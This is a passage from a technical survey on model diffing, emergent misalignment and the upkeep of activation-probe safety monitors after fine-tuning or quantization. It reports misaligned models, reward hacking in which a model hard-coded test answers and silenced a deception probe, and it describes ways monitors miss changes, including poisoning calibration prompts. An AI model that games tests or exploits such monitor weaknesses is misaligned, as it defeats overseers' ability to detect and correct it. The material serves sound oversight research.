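Their correction, BatchTopK, drops the penalty on length and instead limits how many features can be active across a batch of text. Keeping a weak base direction then adds no penalty, and splitting a concept into two features takes up two places within the limit instead of one. They also devised a check that works with either kind of crosscoder. It finds the multiple of a feature's chat direction that best fits the base model's activations, then divides this by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. The ratio is near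 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for a feature equally present in both.

On Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as specific to the chat model, but most failed this check, while most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. The researchers then added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's upper layers, and measured how much closer this brought the predictions to the chat model's own. At the start of an answer, the more chat-specific half of the top BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the original crosscoder, ranking features by relative length did not identify the ones that closed more of the gap.

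Even the corrected crosscoder closed only 59% of the gap over full answers with all its features together, and the part it failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the behavioural difference as those features did. A crosscoder also can't show whether a chat-specific feature is new or an old one that has become active on different text, because it computes only one list of feature strengths for both models.

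About 40% of the chat-specific features were active mainly on template tokens, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at those tokens alone worked at least as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the features. Much of the effect of chat tuning therefore passes through a few positions in the text, and a monitor that reads only other positions might miss it. Several features responded to different grounds for refusal, which fits Joad and colleagues' evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism.

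A crosscoder can also overlook a change because the change is small. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, point out that narrow fine-tuning affects features that are rarely active and contribute little to the reconstruction error, so shared features take up nearly all the available places. Their version adds a loss for predicting the difference $\Delta$ between the two models' activations:

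$$\left\lVert \Delta - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta \right\rVert^2$$

Here $W_{\text{ft}}$ and $W_{\text{base}}$ are the two decoders, and $z_\Delta$ contains only features reserved for differences, so shared features can't absorb the change. They tested the method on ten narrowly fine-tuned models and found features that changed the trained behaviour when used for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations or subtracting it. The method did about as well as a much simpler one that uses no dictionary.

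### Average activation differences

The simpler method comes from Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in middle-layer activations across the samples. To interpret each average, they inserted it into a prompt designed to make the model name the token that an activation represents. They also interpreted it by adding it to the model's activations while the model answered everyday requests.

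The experiments covered 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on false facts, such as bad rules for baking cakes, six became broadly misaligned through training, and six were trained to play a game in which they hid a secret word. The last acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Decoding the average difference in activations between that model and its original gave the tokens "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

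The researchers then gave these results to GPT-5 and asked it what each model had learned. A second model graded GPT-5's answers from 1 to 5, where 2 generally meant that GPT-5 had identified the broad subject.

| What the investigator had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
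| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by making words about baking more likely, whatever the text. To test this, they found the average difference between the two models' activations and reset the fine-tuned model's activations along that direction to their values before fine-tuning. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, while predictions on web text improved in two.

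Mixing in other data removes most of the trace, because a constant bias towards baking now raises the loss on the other data. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 training documents greatly reduced the trace. With 40,000 web texts, the investigator's average grade was no longer above 2 in any setting. Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well once web text was mixed in, but the other two models lost much less. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model false facts without leaving a trace that an investigator can read with this method.

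Averaging can also miss rare changes. If a hidden trigger changes the activations by 10 units but occurs in one text out of a thousand, it adds only 0.01 to the average. The method is best at finding a shift that is present in every text. Such a shift mainly leaves a frozen probe with the wrong alarm threshold.

### Where emergent misalignment sits

Model diffing has produced its clearest results on emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

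The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder trained on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. The researchers ran GPT-4o and its misaligned versions on 44 test prompts and ranked the autoencoder's 2.1 million features by how much their average activity rose in the misaligned versions. They then steered GPT-4o with the top 1,000 features and narrowed these down to the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

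The strongest feature was a "toxic persona" feature, which in pretraining text is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from those of the misaligned versions suppressed the misalignment. Most of the other features involved sarcasm or satire, and which ones became more active depended on the training data. Training on blatantly wrong advice raised features for sarcasm, while training on subtly wrong advice raised one for understatement. A monitor that tracked only the toxic persona feature would miss the changes in these other features.

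The feature's activity could still give an early warning. It rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad and the model scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

A feature can also rise simply because the model has seen a lot of medical text. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) controls for this by fine-tuning a second model on good data from the same field and cancelling out the changes both models share.

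Other work suggests that fine-tuning on different kinds of bad data causes nearly the same change inside a model. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues (2025) computed the difference between one fine-tuned model's mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. According to Wang and colleagues, adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and ablating it made many different misaligned models behave better.

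Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, went from directions to attention heads. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each model, they looked for the heads whose new outputs, copied into the original model, moved its activations furthest along the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five of all three models. Next, they replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model and measured how often it gave misaligned answers:

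| Outputs taken from the original model | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads in the same layers | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The agreement is far beyond chance. All the selected heads were in layers 17 to 22, which contain 96 heads. Three random sets of five heads from those layers would share about 0.01 heads on average. But the searches were not fully independent, because Haseeb and Tahir computed all three directions from the same answers, which the medical model had written. The test of behaviour also used only nine prompts.

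The medical model kept more than half of its misalignment without the new outputs of its five heads, so a map of those heads would be badly incomplete for that model. The same intervention removed about three quarters of the misalignment in the other two models.

### Whether the persona existed before fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens whichever ones make that advice more likely. Because they used an autoencoder trained before the fine-tuning, they could only have found features that the model already had. Steering the original GPT-4o shows that the direction could already cause misalignment, but, as with refusal directions, that doesn't prove the fine-tuned models depend on it.

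*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides a better test because it fixes the location before any misaligned training. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the same speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the speaker had been described. Nadaf computed four main directions of this difference in each of four fields. On a scale where identical sets of directions score 1, the sets from different fields overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random sets.

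Projecting these directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding these directions to the model before fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is strong evidence that the fine-tuning used something already in the model. But the projection also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have removed a more general ability to play a bad character. The result is also surprising because Fel and colleagues' networks readily rebuilt a deleted concept along another direction. Part of the explanation may be that Nadaf measured the narrow behaviour with the same alignment scores as the broad one.

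Once misalignment had formed, it depended less on those directions. Projecting them out of an already misaligned model removed only 36% of the misalignment (confidence interval 17% to 52%). Nadaf can't say whether the rest came through other routes or whether the intervention was weaker at that stage. If there were other routes, training strengthened an old location and also spread the behaviour beyond it. A monitor that read only the old directions might then miss misaligned answers produced elsewhere.

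Knowing the directions in the activations also didn't reveal which weights to change. When Nadaf stopped the weights from updating along those directions during training, the misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Removing the directions from the weights after training also failed. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again after this edit, about 97% of what came back lay in the space the edit had cleared.

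*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) adds some independent support. It found that pretrained and instruction-tuned models' activations on test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could be used to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. Together, these results favour a pre-existing location that fine-tuning strengthens, at least for this behaviour. It is less clear when that location formed. Nadaf extracted the directions from an instruction-tuned model, so they might have formed during instruction tuning. However, Wang and colleagues' features activate on pretraining text, and a version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned similarly, which suggests an earlier origin.

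### What changes after broad post-training

Most of these experiments used models trained briefly on one kind of data. Developers' own post-training covers thousands of tasks, which makes an average difference much harder to interpret. For example, if 100 equally common tasks each push the activations on unrelated text by 1 unit in the same direction, the average push is also 1 unit long. If their directions are all perpendicular to each other, the average is only 0.1 units long and points towards no task in particular.

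Minder, Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary chat tuning left little or no readable trace, while training on a somewhat broader specialist field left a partial one. When they compared a base model with a chat model that had also had narrow training, the investigator could still identify the narrow subject, even though the chat tuning was by far the larger change. They conclude that narrowly fine-tuned research models can make diffing look easier than it would be on a real product. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about their own study, in which they already knew what the bad behaviour was and had prompts that reliably produced it.

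Diffs of models trained with reinforcement learning have given less clear results. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) uses a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model. Despite the title, the features reserved for the trained model contained the strongest changes but did not fully isolate its new skill at using tools. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies the same approach to unrelated models such as Llama and Qwen. Minder and colleagues also found the artefacts of the original penalty in models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning and medical knowledge, so an apparently new feature needs the same check there. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) pairs a base model with its supervised version and with its reinforcement learning version to compare the two kinds of training.

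Developers have started to use this kind of comparison before releasing a model. The alignment assessment in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic's researchers found that this awareness grew during post-training, and that features related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, became active more often. The researchers then steered the model along such features. Another Anthropic system card includes a section on how post-training affected transgressive actions, as part of its analysis of model internals.

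Features may work better than an average difference here because each one is active only on certain text, so thousands of unrelated changes don't get averaged into one vector. But someone still has to decide which of the changed features matter. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) note that nobody had systematically compared feature-based diffs with diffs in which a language model describes how two models behave differently, and that there were no established criteria for judging either. Developers therefore have no standard way to tell whether little has changed when a diff shows nothing alarming.

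## Monitors left unchanged after the model is updated

A diff can show what fine-tuning changed inside a model, but not whether an old monitor still works. Duan tested whether monitors still work after routine updates, none of which was designed to defeat a probe.

### 2,520 frozen probes

Duan trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to detect four properties of a prompt: whether it is harmful, whether it contains personal information, whether much is at stake, and whether it deserves a refusal or only resembles a prompt that does. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers. Duan then froze the probes, updated the models in twelve ways, three of which were available only for Qwen, and scored the same test prompts again. With five probes per setting, this gave 2,520 combinations.

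Five of the updates used quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits so that it takes fewer resources to run. The other seven used fine-tuning: three LoRA adapters (for general instructions, safety and removing personal information from text), the same three merged into the weights, and a QLoRA version of the safety adapter. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop and treated a probe with an AUROC below 0.70 as unusable. The table gives the quantization methods in brackets.

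| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

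Duan argues that the split arises because quantization is meant to preserve what a model computes, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. The evidence that QLoRA is worse than LoRA is weaker than the table suggests, because the QLoRA row covers only a safety adapter while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of adapter, and safety training was the main cause of damage to the harmfulness probes.

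The frequency of large drops also varied greatly with the kind of monitor. Over all twelve updates, 57.1% of the probes for personal information had a large drop, compared with 35.9% for harmfulness, 21.0% for high stakes and 7.9% for refusal. Quantization caused only 16 of the 768 large drops, so at least 82% of the probes for personal information must have had a large drop after fine-tuning. Without those probes, the overall rate after fine-tuning would be just under a third instead of 45%.

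Duan suggests that personal information is a fine detail of the text, that it may lie along directions where activations vary little, and that fine-tuning easily displaces it. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also trained the models to treat text containing personal information differently, and the probes for it were the weakest to begin with. The refusal labels record which prompts the model should refuse, not whether it did, so the low rate for refusal doesn't show that an old probe can predict what the updated model will do.

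There are fewer independent tests than combinations. The LoRA row comes from six adapters, three per model, and the merged adapters failed in almost exactly the same places. The five probes in each setting shared most of their training data. Duan also averaged over six layers, while a developer would normally deploy a probe at the best layer.

### Moved, not erased

To find out whether fine-tuning had removed the information or only moved it, Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cases and measured

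$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{refitted} - \text{frozen}}{\text{original} - \text{frozen}}$$

where each term is an AUROC. If a probe falls from 0.95 to 0.80 and a refitted one reaches 0.947, the recovery is 0.98. Duan's median was 0.981. No linear probe can do well at a layer that has lost every linear trace of a property, so the frozen probe (L1) had failed in these cases while a refitted one (L2) still worked. The new probe may rely partly on other cues that go with the label, but the information needed for the classification was still there.

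Refitting requires labels. Realignment avoids them by using the earlier model as a reference. Run a set of unlabelled prompts through both versions, and let $h_i$ and $h'_i$ be the old and new activations for prompt $i$. A common way to fit the map is to choose the matrix $A$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert h_i - A h'_i \rVert^2$$

The old probe can be applied to $Ah'$ instead of $h'$, where $h'$ is the fine-tuned model's activation and $A$ is a map fitted on pairs of old and new activations to turn the new ones back into the old ones. Suppose a layer's activation has two numbers, the probe reads the first, and fine-tuning rotates every activation by 90 degrees, so that $(3, 1)$ becomes $(-1, 3)$. Without this map, the frozen probe reads −1 instead of 3. Given enough pairs, the fit finds the map that turns $(a, b)$ into $(b, -a)$, which takes $(-1, 3)$ back to $(3, 1)$.

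Duan tried realignment on 216 combinations, and it repaired all 111 that had lost enough accuracy to need it. The probes for personal information returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and the harmfulness probes to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse, so realignment depended on matching each prompt's old and new activations.

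This is good evidence that the updates had mostly moved the information in a way that a linear map could undo. The formal standard for a repair was lenient, though, because a probe only had to recover half the AUROC it had lost. One that fell from 0.95 to 0.75 needed to reach only 0.85. Most probes did much better than that, but probes on other models may not. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, by Shire and Kim, describes a conference submission, *Fighting the Drift* (2026), that followed probes through the post-training of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. The submission reportedly found that realignment closed much of the gap, but sometimes did worse than a refitted probe or even the frozen one.

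Realignment also treats the earlier model's score as correct, since a perfect map would reproduce that score for the same text. That is fine for Duan's four monitors, because whether a prompt contains an address doesn't depend on which model processes it. But if the monitor is meant to detect that the model is about to lie, and fine-tuning has made the model lie more often, the earlier model's score is the wrong target.

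Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to the activations of several hundred fixed example prompts, called anchors, and train the probe on those angles instead of fitting a map. If an update rotates the whole activation space, the angles stay the same. After an update, the developer only has to run the anchors through the new model, and needs no labels.

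These probes held up better than standard ones when Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and 7B to refuse, using LoRA and QLoRA. Shire and Kim report that the standard probes lost 5.1 to 9.7 points of AUROC under LoRA, averaged over layers. The test used the same prompts as Duan's refusal monitor, which was the most stable of the four monitors in Duan's study, so that monitor may not be as stable after other training runs.

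Anchors can fail when the models differ too much. A probe trained on another model to predict whether a maths solution would be correct scored 52% on GPT-OSS-20B, close to guessing. Probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached about 78%, so the model contained information that the original probe failed to detect.

### A good AUROC with a failed alarm

All these results concern ranking, but a deployed monitor also has an alarm threshold.

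Suppose harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with mean 0, harmful ones have mean 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts and 75% of harmful ones. If an update then lowers every score by 1, the order of the scores doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 0.983. But only 37% of harmful prompts now reach the original threshold.

| Effect of the update | Average scores | AUROC | False alarms | Harmful prompts caught |
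|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 3 | 0.983 | 1% | 75% |
| Every score falls by 1 | −1 and 2 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% |
| Every score rises by 1 | 1 and 4 | 0.983 | 9% | 95% |
| Every score grows by half | 0 and 4.5 | 0.983 | 6% | 93% |

Training that strengthens a representation without moving it could produce the last row. In every row, moving the threshold restores the original performance. For example, after the fall of 1, a threshold of 1.33 again gives 1% false alarms and catches 75%.

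Shire and Kim tested for this problem in 18 combinations of a public model update and a dataset. They set each threshold to give 1% false alarms before the update and kept it afterwards. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine combinations, which were mostly steps from a base model to its chat version. In the other nine, which were new releases of chat models and steps within post-training, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

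False alarms rose most when Mistral-7B became a chat model, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral's chat model, the share of harmful prompts the monitor caught instead fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC moved only from 0.978 to 0.973. This nearly matches the fall in the worked example. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes had gone stale.

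For harmfulness, Duan found that recall at a 1% false-alarm rate (the share of positive examples caught at that rate) fell by a median of 10 points. But this measure uses a new threshold, set on the updated scores, so it shows how well the monitor could do after recalibration. It is also coarse, because Duan's test sets had at most about 150 negative examples, and 1% of that is one or two prompts.

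In the nine LoRA fine-tunes that Shire and Kim ran themselves, the median change in AUROC was about −0.009, compared with −0.037 in Duan's study. The reason for the difference is unclear. Shire and Kim's probes averaged over all the tokens of a prompt, read the layer that had worked best before fine-tuning, and had several times as many training examples. Any of these may have made the drop smaller, but the two studies also used different models and training data.

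### Probes trained on the base model

Some developers could train a probe on the base model and use it on every later version. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested this with harmful-request probes from four base models. Each base model had two successors, a chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples curated with its larger model R1. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that contain the same alarming words, the frozen probes' AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027. The difference of means had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC.

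The thresholds did less well. On the base models, the probes at their default setting flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. On the reasoning models, they flagged 38% to 68%.

*The Base Case* (2026), an anonymous submission to ACL Rolling Review, argues in its subtitle that probes trained on the base model best withstand later training. As Shire and Kim describe it, the study trained probes at several stages of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B and ran each one, unchanged, on the other stages and on fine-tuned versions of the final model. The probes' ranking of prompts held up, but a threshold set for 5% false alarms drifted from that rate, though less when the starting model had already been post-trained. A base-trained probe may therefore be the most durable detector but still need a new threshold once the base model becomes a chat model.

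This approach suits concepts that a model learns in pretraining. It would work poorly for refusal, because Du and colleagues found that removing the base model's refusal direction from the chat model had almost no effect. Keeping the base probe also means giving up some accuracy. In all eight of Tsatsos's comparisons, a probe trained on the successor did better than the base probe had done on the base model. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) likewise found lower error on OLMo-3's post-trained versions than on the base model for every number of labels tested.

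Reinforcement learning gives less consistent results. Tsatsos left out models trained by reinforcement learning alone because their activations had barely moved, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998 to the base model's. But *The Probe Went Silent*, by bigsnarfdude, describes an experiment by the research organisation FAR.AI in which ordinary reinforcement learning on coding lowered a general deception probe's AUROC from 0.991 to 0.376. The model had learned to hard-code the answers to tests, and the reward included no penalty based on the probe's score. Perhaps the model stopped representing hard-coding as deceptive. If so, refitting the probe on ordinary lies would not fix the probe.

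### What developers have published about upkeep

Anthropic and Google have described in some detail how they build probes. Anthropic's *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) found that linear probes matched the performance of a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. But the probes depend on the monitored model because they read its activations.

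Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold for Google's cyber-misuse probes by minimising a weighted sum of errors. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. An update that raised false alarms as much as Mistral's did would therefore add a lot to that sum, even if the probe also caught more attacks.

Refitting such a probe takes considerable work. Cybersecurity experts labelled many of the examples, and the researchers trained each design with 100 random seeds. Training on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Without training on long prompts, a simple linear probe missed 99% of the attacks in them, so a developer who refits a probe only on short examples could fix one failure but introduce another.

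There appears to be no public account of whether Google, Anthropic or OpenAI retrains its probes after every model update, or what checks would prompt retraining. Shire and Kim report that *NeuroFilter* (2026), a study of privacy monitors by researchers outside these companies, recommends retraining probes after fine-tuning and recalibrating them after model updates.

### A maintenance procedure

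Developers should check a monitor after any update that changes the model's weights, even a small adapter or a short training run. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on one general and two safety datasets, the monitor's alarm rate was furthest from its target after 25 steps and closer to it after 400. The safety data moved the rate five to seven times as far as the general data did. Shire and Kim trained each version only once, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but developers can't assume that an update is harmless to a monitor because it is short or meant to improve safety.

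A probe needs a lighter check after quantization, because it usually keeps working. But the compressed model may behave differently. Shire and Kim cite another submission in which a probe kept its AUROC after compression, but this did not guarantee that the model still refused harmful requests.

The test that takes the least work is to run stored harmless prompts through the updated model and count the alarms. Shire and Kim compared this with a rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria across many layers of their first group of models. Where the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, counting alarms detected 93.6% of cases, while the AUROC rule detected 1.9%. Counting also flagged 11.4% of cases where the rate had changed less.

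The number of stored prompts limits how small a change the developer can detect from the alarm count. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a 1% target, the developer expects 10 alarms, but chance alone will often produce from 4 to 16. With 5,000 prompts, the expected number is 50 and the usual range is about 36 to 64.

The developer needs labelled harmful examples to measure how many harmful prompts the monitor misses, since harmless prompts can't show this. The developer should report both AUROC and the share caught at the live threshold for each category of harm, because an overall figure can hide a failure in one category. When Shire and Kim trained updates to weaken detection of a single category, the AUROC rule and a check based on harmless prompts sometimes both missed the change. Testing on labelled examples from each category, kept secret from the attacker, revealed every such case.

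The results of these tests indicate the repair:

| Result on the updated model | Repair |
|---|---|
| AUROC is stable, but the alarm rate has moved | Reset the threshold on harmless prompts |
| AUROC has fallen, and realignment restores it on labelled test examples | Realign, then reset the threshold |
| Realignment fails, but a new linear probe works | Refit the probe and choose a new threshold |
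| A new linear probe fails at the old layer | Try a nonlinear probe or another layer |
| No probe works | Use a monitor that reads the text |

Resetting the threshold brought false alarms back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target in Shire and Kim's first nine cases. It doesn't always restore detection, though. On the Mistral update with the largest rise, the monitor caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset. Realignment left the alarm rate too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case with one kind of map, and in 13 of 27 cases with another kind limited to rotations and reflections. A developer who realigns a probe therefore still has to check its threshold.

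The stored prompts have to come from the same kind of traffic as the original ones, and nobody else should be able to alter them. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score. Someone who adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores can push the threshold above the score of every harmless prompt. When Shire and Kim tried this, the monitor caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

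A developer who runs many monitors may find it hard to check them all at once. Duan trained a predictor to identify which monitors would degrade, using only facts known before testing the update, such as the layer, the kind of update and the geometry of the original activations. It ranked the risks better than a table of past averages did, but the advantage was small for a language model absent from its training data. Developers can use such predictions to choose which monitors to check first, but not as a substitute for checking them.

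Refitting depends on the labels more than the other repairs do, because the probe learns whatever separates the labelled groups. In Tsatsos's tests on XSTest, a classifier given only the words scored 0.728, while the probes scored 0.878 to 0.931. On another set of prompts, the classifier scored 0.640 and the weakest probe 0.669. A refitted probe can therefore appear to work while performing little better than a word-only classifier, unless its test set includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

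The developer also has to know which labels are still correct. A label such as "contains a phone number" describes the text, so it stays correct after any update. A label such as "the model refuses this" or "this answer is a lie" describes an earlier model's behaviour, so someone has to run the new model and judge its answers again. Any mistakes the judges make will pass into the refitted probe.

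### Monitors that read individual components

Nearly all of this evidence concerns probes on the residual stream. No published study appears to have frozen a monitor that reads particular attention heads or neurons and tested it across a comparable range of routine updates. Duan's percentages give little indication of how such a monitor would perform.

The circuit studies give reasons both to trust and to doubt a monitor left unchanged after fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues found that the same 72 attention heads could still do most of the box task after the model was trained on arithmetic. But when Chhabra and colleagues trained a model on wrong answers, the training reversed what a name mover head promoted, even though the head stayed in the circuit.

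A monitor of this kind needs a causal test as well as an accuracy test. Suppose removing five mapped heads stopped 80% of a behaviour before an update but stops only 30% afterwards. If the behaviour is as strong as before, most of it no longer depends on those heads alone, and the developer needs to map the updated model again with the same method. Refitting a classifier on the old five heads could hide the problem, because their outputs may still reveal the subject of the text even when other heads now produce the behaviour.
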